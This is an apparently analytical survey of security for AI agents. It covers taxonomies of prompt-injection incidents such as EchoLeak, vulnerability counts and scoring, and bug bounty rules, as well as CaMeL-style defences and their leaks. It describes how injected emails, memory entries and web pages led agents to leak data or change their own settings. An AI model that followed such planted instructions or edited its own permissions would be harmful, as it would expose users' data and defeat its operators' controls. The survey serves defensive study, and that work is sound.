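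EchoLeak fits two of Chu's layers, although he defines them so that each has its own kind of attack surface. The email reached the model through retrieval, which he puts in the memory layer, but it was also outside content that a tool returned, which he puts in tool execution. Under his rule for ambiguous papers, EchoLeak would go in the memory layer because it is the lower of the two.

The time scale is also open to argument, but "instantaneous" is the better label under Chu's rules. His cross-session category requires the agent to save the content to its own memory, and Copilot never saved the email. The attack still resembles a cross-session one because the email might wait in the inbox for days before Copilot retrieved it, which would give the victim's company time to find it.

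Very broad categories can easily cover every threat, but a category such as "existing security failure" is little help in deciding what to fix. Detailed catalogues are more useful but go out of date faster. MITRE has dealt with this by adding entries to ATLAS in frequent releases, so a rise in its count over time could mean that attacks increased or only that MITRE added more names for them.

**Repeatable assignment** is the criterion with the least evidence. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

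```
kappa = (observed - chance) / (1 - chance)
```

Hossain and colleagues report 94% agreement on types of vulnerability and a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, which suggests that one category dominated the sample. The test covered only 15 papers, so it is weak evidence of agreement on rare categories such as the action layer, where they found their most striking result. Chu did not have a second person classify his papers.

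A better test would give several analysts the same set of incident reports, including EchoLeak, and have them apply each scheme separately. The analysts should be able to choose several labels for each incident, because a company repairing Copilot needs to know about the email, the link filter and the Teams service. To count incidents, they would also need a rule for choosing a primary label. Otherwise, EchoLeak could count as prompt injection in one database and as a data leak in another.

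## How many flaws in AI software are new in kind, and how they are scored and repaired

EchoLeak worked only because a model followed a stranger's instructions. Many other flaws in AI software don't involve a model, because AI products also contain login pages, file uploads and network code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates the two groups by whether an attack on each flaw has to involve the model.

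### Flaws that need a model

They define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as a software vulnerability "triggered by the action of LLMs". The action can take three forms:

1. The model writes code, a query or a command, and other software runs it. In CVE-2023-29374, a component of LangChain, a toolkit for building LLM applications, answered maths questions by running code that the model wrote. An attacker could phrase a question so that the model wrote harmful code.
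2. The model chooses a tool or fills in its arguments. CVE-2025-5273 is in mcp-markdownify-server, an MCP server that converts files to a simple text format. The attack depends on the model making the tool call that the attacker wants.
3. Other software displays, parses or evaluates the model's output unsafely. CVE-2025-9141 is in vLLM, a program for running language models. The part that reads the model's tool calls could execute code contained in them.

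The first and third forms can be hard to tell apart, since LangChain's component also used the model's output unsafely.

Ma and colleagues use the term "LLM-ecosystem vulnerability" for a flaw in LLM software that doesn't need the model. Their example is CVE-2024-11394 in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Loading a malicious model file with the library can run an attacker's code before the model produces any output. The cause is unsafe deserialisation, or turning stored data back into program objects without checking it. Programmers knew about this problem long before LLMs. The path traversal in a chat page, from the earlier list of five cases, would also belong in this category.

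### The count

Ma and colleagues began with 230 open-source components listed on huntr, a bug bounty platform that pays outsiders who report flaws in AI software. They searched three public databases for these components and removed duplicates, which left 2,888 records. Five researchers independently labelled each record, then settled disagreements by discussion.

They judged 2,772 of the records unrelated to LLMs and kept 116. Of these, 41 required the model and 75 did not. The 41 fall into five categories:

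| Category | What happens to the model's output | Flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated code or expressions | A program executes it | 20 |
| Generated queries | A database runs it | 7 |
| Agent or tool actions | It selects a tool or supplies the arguments | 7 |
| Output rendering | A page displays it as active content | 4 |
| Output parsing or dispatch | A parser or handler acts on it | 3 |

Flaws that need a model make up 1.4% of all 2,888 records and 35% of the 116 that Ma and colleagues kept. The first figure is lower because huntr also lists general machine-learning software. The second is probably too high. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) found 226 GitHub advisories for LLM packages between January 2025 and January 2026 alone, almost twice as many as Ma and colleagues kept for 2023 to 2025. Ma and colleagues must have defined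 relevance more strictly or left out flaws for some other reason. For example, all 116 come with a patch and working tests, so flaws that were hard to test may be missing.

Ma and colleagues report that only 11 of the 1,229 flaws (0.9%) in an earlier dataset needed a model, although the dataset was meant to cover the software supply chain of LLM applications.

Of the 41 model-dependent flaws, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical in severity. The paper's abstract gives a gap of 15.5% over LLM-ecosystem flaws and 30.3% over conventional ones, but its body gives 28.8% and 35.1%, so the size of the gap is unclear. The high share of critical ratings may come partly from the types of flaw in this group, since nearly half of the 41 let an attacker execute code.

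### Old mistakes reached by a new route

Four familiar CWE types, covering injection of code, SQL, commands and other input, account for 65.9% of the 41 flaws. Shifat and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, using keywords to find 295 GitHub advisories that mention LLM components. The advisories included 99 CWE types but no new class of coding mistake. Code injection was the most common, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation.

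This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because whoever writes an advisory picks a label from an existing catalogue, so a new kind of flaw could easily end up under an old name. Shifat and colleagues cite a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing package. Its label, code injection, correctly describes the mistake in the code but not the attack's route through prompt templates. When they classified 100 of the advisories by OWASP's 2025 risks, they assigned 44% to supply chain, 20% to excessive agency and 18% to prompt injection, and gave more than one label to 37%.

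In most of these cases the programmer made the old mistake of trusting text that an attacker can influence, as programmers have done with browser cookies. The mistake is easier to make with a model because the text comes from a component that the programmer installed and may think of as part of the system. All 41 flaws are therefore new in how an attacker reaches the error, though few are new as coding errors.

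### What the counts leave out

The dataset covers only open-source components, so it excludes flaws in hosted products such as ChatGPT or Copilot. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE number but could not have been among the 41. Hosted products presumably also have many ordinary flaws that are never made public, so excluding these products doesn't necessarily make the share of model-dependent flaws too low.

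Many prompt injections never receive a CVE, partly because vendors may not consider them security flaws. In November 2026, the *Common Weakness Enumeration* page of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, showed 29 records with the label for prompt injection, compared with the 28,436 that GCVE listed for SQL injection. The prompt injection label is much newer, and some records of prompt injection carry a different label. Shifat and colleagues point out that GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved, so anyone counting such flaws has to read the advisories.

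The third omission is the hardest to correct. The theft of the price list exploits no faulty code, so a database of software flaws has no obvious place for it. The same is true of a false fact planted in an agent's memory.

According to notes by the CVE Program (2026), the researcher Jerry Gamblin warned at a forum in July against using the number of CVEs as a measure of risk, because CVE exists to solve a naming problem. He was objecting to panic about rising numbers, but by the same reasoning, a low number doesn't show that risk is low.

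### Reproducing an attack that sometimes works

Wiley's SQL injection works every time he repeats it against the same version of the shop, so a developer can confirm the flaw with one test and rerun that test to confirm the repair. A prompt injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a tester has to measure how often it succeeds.

Low rates are hard to measure. If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success at all. It takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A persistent attacker has better prospects, if each attempt is independent and has the same 1% chance:

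```
100 attempts: 1 - 0.99^100 = 63.4%
500 attempts: 1 - 0.99^500 = 99.3%
```

The assumption of independence matters a lot because a measured rate of 1% is an average, which can hide large differences between assistants with different instructions and tools. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt works against a randomly chosen assistant, using invented cases with the same average.

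| How the 1% average arises | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every assistant complies 1% of the time | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| Half comply 2% of the time, half never | 43.4% | 50.0% |
| A tenth comply 10% of the time, the rest never | 10.0% | 10.0% |

In the last case, the attacker gains almost nothing from attempts 101 to 500, because the vulnerable assistants have already complied. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 showed a milder version of this pattern.

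The formula's estimate can also be too low. A real attacker learns from failures and changes the message, so the five-hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. But a company that notices the first fifty attempts might block the sender. Testers should therefore also report how the rate varied between targets and how it changed with repetition.

Some model-dependent flaws can avoid this problem. Ma and colleagues tested repairs without running a model. They fed the software a fixed set of malicious outputs, as if a model had produced them, and checked whether it handled them safely. This works for an attack on LangChain's maths component because only the first step depends on chance. The model may or may not write harmful code, but if it does, the program always runs it. Developers can test that second step like any other bug. The theft of the price list has no such second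 step, because the mail tool is supposed to send email.

### Who gets a CVE

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Organisations that issue CVE numbers may not refuse one solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. They should also issue a number even if no fix exists, so the lack of a complete fix for prompt injection is no reason to refuse.

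Under another rule, which causes more difficulty, getting past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not normally count as a vulnerability. A model's training to resist injection and a filter that looks for suspicious text both seem to fit that description. If so, getting an email past the filter would not normally count as a vulnerability in itself, even if the filter was the company's main defence.

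The rule has exceptions for when a technique is "fundamentally ineffective" and for when its implementation has a specific flaw. EchoLeak's link filter, which missed one way of writing a link, arguably falls under the second. A researcher could use the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues to argue that the first applies. A vendor could reply that its newest model resists 98% of attacks on a benchmark. The rules don't specify a success rate at which a defence becomes ineffective.

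The supplier usually decides first whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses to issue a number or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a more senior organisation in the programme must decide. An issuer that can't clearly decide should lean towards issuing the number.

It is also unclear whether a prompt injection vulnerability is a flaw in the model or in the application. Under the CVE Program's general rule, when several products are vulnerable because they use another product, each gets its own CVE if there is a secure way to use that other product. Otherwise, they all share one. A single CVE for models following injected instructions would be nearly useless, because it would apply to almost every LLM application and no one could install a patch for it. It is more practical to assume that developers can use a model securely by limiting its tools,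 and to assign a CVE to each application that doesn't limit them.

The programme's AI working group tends to agree. In October 2025, while drafting a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive a CVE number, it emphasised that most problems arise in the applications and not in the models, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). Other Board minutes mention a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI, which suggests that the group did not consider the answer obvious.

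Some prompt injections get numbers. CIRCL shows a record for one in GitLab, which a researcher reported through GitLab's bounty programme. The record lists the affected versions, like any other. The flaw in the email assistant would probably not get a number if the company built the assistant only for its own staff, because the rules advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available.

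### Severity scores

CVSS scores only a flaw's innate characteristics, but a hidden instruction that is just a nuisance when the assistant only drafts replies can cause a data breach when the assistant also sends them. CVSS also has just two values for attack complexity, low and high, so it can't properly distinguish an injection that works 1% of the time from one that works 40%.

OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to supplement CVSS. AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and adds an Agentic AI Risk Score, according to a summary of Giguere, *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*. *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, by kenhuangus, describes an early version that measured an agent's autonomy, manipulation of its goals and weaknesses in multi-agent systems. OWASP intends the scores to help organisations decide whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or shut it down.

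Lakera, an AI security vendor, argues that CVSS was not built for agents and that a flaw which looks moderate can become catastrophic once an agent acts on it. The argument is good for flaws in software such as mail tools, where the damage depends on the other tools and data available. It is less convincing for model-dependent flaws in general, since half of the 41 in Ma and colleagues' dataset are already rated critical. CVSS scores already seem to reflect the danger when a model's output reaches a program that runs code, so adding points for autonomy could count that danger twice.

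AIVSS is also unfinished. An anonymous guide, *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, reports that version 0.8 is under community review, that nobody has finished validating its weights, and that OWASP has not specified how AIVSS scores relate to CVE or NVD records. Security teams that want to compare an agent's flaws with those in their other software still have to rely mainly on CVSS.

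### What bounty programmes pay for

OpenAI's 2023 bounty programme promised credit for reporting a unique flaw that "leads to a code or configuration change" (Fortune, 2023). This condition suits web flaws, but the response to a prompt injection might only be more training data for the next model.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme for problems that pose real risks but do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of attacks in which a third party's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for certain kinds, such as those involving biological risks. Researchers can also report other flaws that could directly harm users, provided there are "discrete remediation steps",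 meaning specific actions OpenAI could take to address them.

The 50% threshold saves OpenAI from running hundreds of trials to check each report, but it also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. An email that works 1% of the time, sent once to each of 1,000 assistants, would take over about ten of them if the rate held. A lower threshold for the most harmful actions would make sense, even if those reports took more trials to check. The threshold isn't comparable with the benchmark rates that AI companies publish, which average over many attacks. A model could resist 98% of the attacks in a benchmark and still have one weakness that an attacker can exploit every time.

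Google also pays for reports of harmful prompt injections. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives as qualifying examples a prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. SecurityWeek reports that base rewards reach $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

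Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* lists several reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the original programme. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, and there may be infinitely many jailbreaks. It is also hard to tell whether two of them are duplicates, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.

Prompt injection also has the problem of duplicates, since an attacker can reword a malicious email endlessly. But an injection usually needs a route to do harm, such as an automatically loaded image, so a vendor can treat every email that uses the same route as one flaw and pay for it once. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text has no such route to identify or close.

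### What counts as a fix

Some model-dependent flaws are fixed the same way as ordinary ones, with a code change and a new version number. One record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* concerns Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools from Amazon. A crafted prompt could bypass the step where a person approves a command, and then run Python code on the agent's computer. Users fix the flaw by upgrading to version 0.8.5, which presumably restores the approval step without making any model better at refusing the prompt.

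When a flaw has no faulty code to fix, developers have three main options. They can retrain the model, which lowers an attack's odds of success, but they need hundreds of trials to measure the reduction, and the new model may behave differently in other ways. They can add a filter, which an attacker may learn to evade. Or they can remove a permission, such as the email assistant's permission to send mail, which reliably prevents the harmful action, but the product loses a feature.

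Like David C, OWASP recommends limiting what the model may do and where its output may go, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which cover the misuse of product features in general, similarly distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in useful features that need protection against exploitation at scale. Prompt injection is closer to an abuse risk when it exploits only permitted tools.

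### Can AI agents repair these flaws?

Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI coding agents could patch the flaws in their dataset. They combined five repair agents with four models, for 20 configurations. A patch counted as successful only if the software still built, blocked every test attack and passed every test of its normal functions.

The configurations repaired an average of 25.8% of the model-dependent flaws, compared with about 36.6% of the 75 LLM-ecosystem flaws. The paper describes the first rate as 10.8% lower than the rate for other flaws, but its results table shows that the difference is 10.8 percentage points, or about 30% in relative terms.

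The paper's introduction describes the 10.8-point gap as a comparison with conventional flaws, but its results give a gap of 15.5 points for those. The larger figure is much less reliable because it appears to compare the average for all 20 configurations with published scores for only seven of them. Six of those scores came from SWE-bench, a test of fixing ordinary bugs.

The smaller gap is the fairer comparison because the same configurations attempted both groups, but it may still have causes other than the model's involvement. The developers' own patches changed a median of 43 lines for the model-dependent flaws and 14 for the others, and longer repairs are usually harder. In a regression, the odds of successfully repairing a model-dependent flaw were 0.58 times those for the other flaws (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). When the researchers controlled for all their factors together,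 including programming language, severity and year, the ratio rose to 0.78. They take this as confirmation, but they give no interval for it, so readers can't tell whether it is compatible with a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference.

The best configuration, the agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, nearly closed the gap, with 53.7% against 56.0%. It repaired 15 of the 20 flaws in which a program runs generated code, but only 5 of the 18 that involved queries, tool actions or rendering. Fifteen of the 20 configurations repaired no rendering flaws, though the test included only four.

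Absolute success rates will probably go out of date quickly, since one of the four models was GPT-4o from 2024. They also depend on the software around the model. *CVE-Factory* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 42.3% of a different set of security flaws with one agent and 27.8% with another.

The repair agents most often failed by leaving part of the attack open. Less often, they stopped the attack but broke something that users needed. One example is CVE-2024-12911 in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data. LlamaIndex ran SQL queries that the model wrote, so an attacker could create files on the computer by getting the model to write a command that attaches a new database. One agent added a filter for dangerous words, which also rejected harmless queries that contained a name such as "attach".

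In LlamaIndex the model writes the command itself, so a parameterised query would not have solved this problem. The developers instead used a feature of the SQLite database that checks each operation as it takes place. This feature blocks any attempt to attach a database, however the query is worded, but still allows ordinary reads.

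## Which principles of classic security carry over to agents

The SQLite feature that fixed LlamaIndex is a small reference monitor, because it checks every operation against a rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should protect whole agents in this way, using five principles that long predate language models: least privilege, complete mediation, a tamper-resistant trusted base, secure information flow and allowance for human error. All five apply to the email assistant, but some are much easier to apply than others.

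### Least privilege when the task is a sentence

An Android app does a fixed set of jobs. Its developer picks permissions from a list, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. A company with an email assistant can similarly remove any tool the assistant never uses, such as one that deletes files.

The remaining permissions are still broader than any one task requires. As with the agent that commented on a GitLab issue, nobody knows which permissions the task needs until the employee types the request.

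Something then has to turn that request into rules that software can enforce. A language model can do this, but without a guarantee that the rules are correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that the rules count as correct when they allow and forbid exactly the same actions as the request in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can fully check this because ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, "Send them whatever they need" might or might not include the price list. Researchers would have to define terms such as "sensitive", make the check reliable, and limit how far the rules can stray from the request.

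Christodorescu and colleagues note that when the employee asks for something new, the assistant could clear its context window and start again with fresh permissions. This is secure, but the assistant loses everything it has learned.

### Complete mediation and indirect routes

Complete mediation means that every request across the security boundary goes through the reference monitor. The company can put a check in the code that runs the mail tool, so that messages go only to existing suppliers. This works if the agent has no other way to send data out.

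If the company adds a tool that operates a web browser, the assistant could send the same message by clicking through a webmail page. The monitor would record only a click at certain screen coordinates, which could correspond to many different actions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests a browser agent's clicks produce, because these show what the agent is doing. ceLLMate needs help from the developers of each website, and somebody still has to write the policy.

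Indirect routes to the internet are easy to miss. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had restricted its agents' direct internet connections, but the agents could still reach a shared service that supplied software packages and made outside requests on their behalf. EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft Teams service in much the same way.

### A trusted base that the agent can't change

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a system to be secure, including the operating system, the reference monitor and the policy. Attackers must not be able to alter it, so many computers check at start-up that their operating system is genuine.

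The assistant's list of approved recipients therefore has to be somewhere the assistant can't write. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit its own settings file, so injected text could make it add malicious commands to the list of those that ran automatically. Conventional security has a remedy that works here, which is to make the file read-only for the agent and let only a person change it.

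Memory is harder to protect because it is only useful if the assistant can write to it. In the SpAIware attack, ChatGPT saved an attacker's text and later treated it as the user's preference. A company could treat all saved notes as untrusted, but then the assistant would give the user's real preferences no more authority than a supplier's email.

Some developers use a second model to approve tool calls, which makes that model part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to memory protection that works only some of the time. They consider it "perhaps impossible" to build provable defences on such a component.

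### Information flow through a model

Least privilege determines whether the assistant may read the price list, and information-flow control limits where the contents may go once it has been read. The software labels each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from it, and checks the label before the data leaves the system.

An ordinary program makes this manageable because the code shows which values went into each result. A model's output could depend on anything in its context window, so for now the only safe assumption is that it inherits every label:

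```
labels(reply) = labels(request) ∪ labels(supplier's email)
                ∪ labels(order file) ∪ labels(price list)
```

If a confidential price list was in the context window, the reply is labeled confidential too, even if it says only that the order ships on Tuesday. After a few steps, nearly everything has every label, and the labels no longer help the monitor decide what to allow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests several ways to make labels more precise, such as removing one source and measuring how the agent's actions change, but treats them all as open research.

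Information-flow systems also need exceptions. Declassification permits a particular release of secret data, and endorsement lets a program treat some untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The assistant might need both exceptions to send a supplier an answer based on internal records. Someone has to authorise them, often the employee.

### People who approve without reading

Classic security assumes that users will accept warnings they don't understand, administrators will grant too much access, and developers will write faulty checks. The same assumption holds for agents, and it is an argument against the common practice of asking the user to confirm every risky action.

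Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, examine an email and calendar assistant much like the company's. Reviewing a draft is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice interface. Even a careful reader may miss stolen data that an attacker has encoded in invisible characters. Users also make mistakes when they are tired. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

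Users might pay more attention to approval prompts if they saw fewer of them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes letting read-only actions run after a basic check, asking for quick confirmation of changes within the user's own environment, and requiring strong approval for anything irreversible or externally visible. This would help an agent that mostly sorts files. But sending email requires strong approval under this scheme, so an assistant that mainly answers suppliers would still ask for approval constantly.

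### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the five principles to eleven attacks on real products. Its summary table classifies all eleven as violations of secure information flow, so the last column here lists only the other principles each attack violates.

| Attack | What happened | Other principles violated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A malicious message led Copilot to hide private data in a link, which the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
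| Devin, exposed ports | A website led the coding agent to put its whole file system online | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory (SpAIware) | A document or website planted instructions that leaked later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The agent changed its own settings to allow malicious commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script that stole the user's login token | Complete mediation |
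| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that hijacked the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub issue led the browser agent to copy personal data into an attacker's page | Human error |
| Devin, secret leaks | A planted prompt led the agent to send out stored secrets | Least privilege |
| Cursor (AgentFlayer) | A ticket in a project tracker led the code editor to leak credentials | Least privilege |
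| Claude Code | A code file led the agent to leak secrets through ping | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led the agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal | Least privilege, human error |

Least privilege appears six times, complete mediation three times, and tamper resistance and human error twice each. These counts are a poor guide to how often each principle fails in practice. Ten of the attacks come from the blog Embrace The Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation, and most of them steal data. A set of attacks that mainly deleted files would probably include fewer information-flow violations.

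The classifications are also somewhat uncertain. In its discussion, the paper adds least privilege for SpAIware, adds complete mediation and tamper resistance for AgentFlayer, and mentions only information flow for Operator.

The researchers argue that the principles could have prevented these attacks, but they did not test this by rebuilding the products. Their argument is strong for Amp, because an agent can't edit a file that the operating system won't let it write to. It is weaker for Copilot. The researchers propose blocking hidden data in links and requiring approval for access to sensitive data, but admit that nobody can list every safe web address and that these defences would be incomplete.

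### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, puts several of these principles into one working system. It uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan line by line. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design, which would handle the late-order email as follows:

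1. The privileged model receives the employee's request but none of the emails or files. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as an order number, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, though they differ from the references that Hardy proposed.
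5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

The plan might look like this:

```
email  = read_latest_email(supplier)
number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
order  = read_order(number)
reply  = quarantined_model("Answer the question", email, order)
send_email(supplier, reply)
```

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to send the price list to a second address. Even if those instructions fully control the quarantined model's output, that model can't call a tool, and no step in the plan opens the price list or writes to anyone else.

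The attacker could instead make the quarantined model return another customer's order number. The plan would then fetch the wrong record and put it in the reply. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, which is why CaMeL also tags data. If the tags show that the supplier may not read that record, the policy blocks the reply. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023 and credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw.

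CaMeL also helps with the task that simple capabilities could not handle, comparing a supplier's quote with the confidential price list. A reply based on both inherits the price list's restrictions, so the interpreter can stop it from reaching the supplier. But the interpreter would also stop a harmless reply that says only that the quote is too high, unless the employee approves an exception.

Some attacks still work. For example, hidden text could make the quarantined model write that the company accepts a surcharge. A policy that allows the assistant to answer mail at all would probably allow this reply, because it would go to the right supplier and contain nothing secret.

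### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark for agents that handle office work, team messages, banking and travel. It has 97 legitimate tasks and 35 goals for attackers, who hide their instructions in the results that tools return. Several groups have reported results for CaMeL on it:

| Source | Setup | Legitimate tasks completed | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
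| Tallam and Miller | Second-hand figure for the original system | 67% | Not given |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, no attacks | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
| *SecureClaw* | Released code, adapted to the benchmark | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |

The 67% is the least reliable figure, because the reference Tallam and Miller give for it lists a different paper. The third row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system that completed 59 of the 97 tasks. *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to its test setup, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. No attacks on CaMeL succeeded in that comparison, but it completed only 31% of the legitimate tasks when attacks were present, compared with 57% for SecureClaw.

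Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL alongside their own extension of it, and their results help explain the missing tasks. Both systems failed 22 tasks because the model's plan didn't do what the user wanted, and both blocked another 17 for security reasons even though nobody was attacking. CaMeL also missed nine tasks that the extension completed, mostly because CaMeL's checks are stricter. Its security checks therefore blocked between 17 and 26 of the 48 tasks it missed. A stronger model would probably write better plans, but it wouldn't stop the security policy from blocking legitimate actions.

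*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a similar drop on the banking tasks alone, where CaMeL completed half as many tasks with its policy checks turned on. A company that turned off the checks to complete more tasks would keep the separate planner but lose the protection against altered data.

### What CaMeL doesn't protect

CaMeL trusts the employee's request, so if the employee pastes in a passage from a malicious web page, the privileged model reads the attacker's text and may put it into the plan. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for agents, adds that CaMeL depends on correct policies and that several permitted flows can combine into a harmful one. For example, a supplier might be allowed to know the date of one order and the size of another, and the two together could reveal the company's production plans.

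Data can also leak through side channels, which reveal a secret without sending it directly. If a plan loads an outside web page once for each unpaid invoice, the page's owner can count the invoices.

Garby and colleagues identify two more leaks. In a simplified version of the first, a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the flag as secret. The program can then send an email that depends on the flag and reveals that the balance is high. An outsider can't write the program, so an attack would presumably need one that already had this structure.

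The second leak comes from the code that restarts a plan after an error. Whether a policy blocked the plan can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. CaMeL doesn't track information through these restarts, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

Their own system, LLMbda, tracks labels through the entire program. They used proof-checking software to prove a form of noninterference, roughly meaning that changing secret data doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built with LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that strong enforcement need not reduce task completion as much as it does in CaMeL, but they tested only one of AgentDojo's four areas. The two successful attacks also show that a proof about labels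 doesn't guarantee safety from every attack in the benchmark.

CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so it has trouble with rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues check the complete plan before any tool runs, using software that explores every path the plan could take. One of their rules is:

```
AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)
```

AG means "in every state, on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient whenever the agent sends a direct message. Other rules can require approval before a certain action, or require the agent to close every ticket it opens. Their system caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the test shows a gap in CaMeL's coverage but not how often that gap matters.

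Planning in advance is hardest when an agent works through a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model writes a plan with branches for many possible screens. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, counting a task as done if any of several attempts succeeded. Attackers couldn't add new actions, but a fake cookie notice could steer the agent down a branch that led to a malicious website.

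Dividing the work among several agents seems to reduce task completion less than protecting each agent does. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), protecting each agent with CaMeL substantially reduced the number of completed tasks, and a version designed for groups of agents generally reduced it further, but by a smaller amount.

### Six simpler designs

An agent with a narrow job may not need all of CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

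| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Very little through retrieved text |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what a message says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
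| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles text only by reference, while another reads it | Change the text that the second model writes |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change values in the program, unless other checks stop it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Attack through other text that remains |

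An action selector would suit a company whose suppliers only ask whether an order has shipped. Map-reduce could help the assistant find invoices among its attachments, because a malicious attachment could at worst be mistaken for an invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend three of the patterns for their email assistant: plan then execute, dual LLM and code then execute. They think these would rarely make it less useful, because the choice and order of its actions should seldom depend on untrusted text. This is plausible for a task such as telling regular contacts about a holiday, but less so for the company's late orders, where a file might contain instructions for staff to contact the logistics team in certain cases. The assistant would have to treat that file as trusted or have its contents before planning. The paper supports the patterns with ten case studies but no measurements,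 so AgentDojo provides better evidence of how much such designs reduce an agent's usefulness.

### The case for treating agents as a systems problem

Agent security can be seen as ordinary systems security with a new untrusted component, the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports this view partly by pointing out that attackers repeatedly defeated defences built into image classifiers and are now defeating those built into language models.

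Explicit rules also let an administrator see why the software blocked a message, and let analysts check a policy against a specification instead of testing it only against known attacks. Removing a permission while leaving everything else unchanged can't allow the agent to do anything that was previously forbidden, whereas retraining a model could.

### The case for making models robust

The opposing view is that agent security is mainly a problem of model robustness. The best argument for it is that rules can't express much of what people want. For example, a monitor that checks recipients and labels can't detect whether a reply commits the company to a surcharge, because that depends on what the reply means. Even *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context and can't be expressed in formal policy languages.

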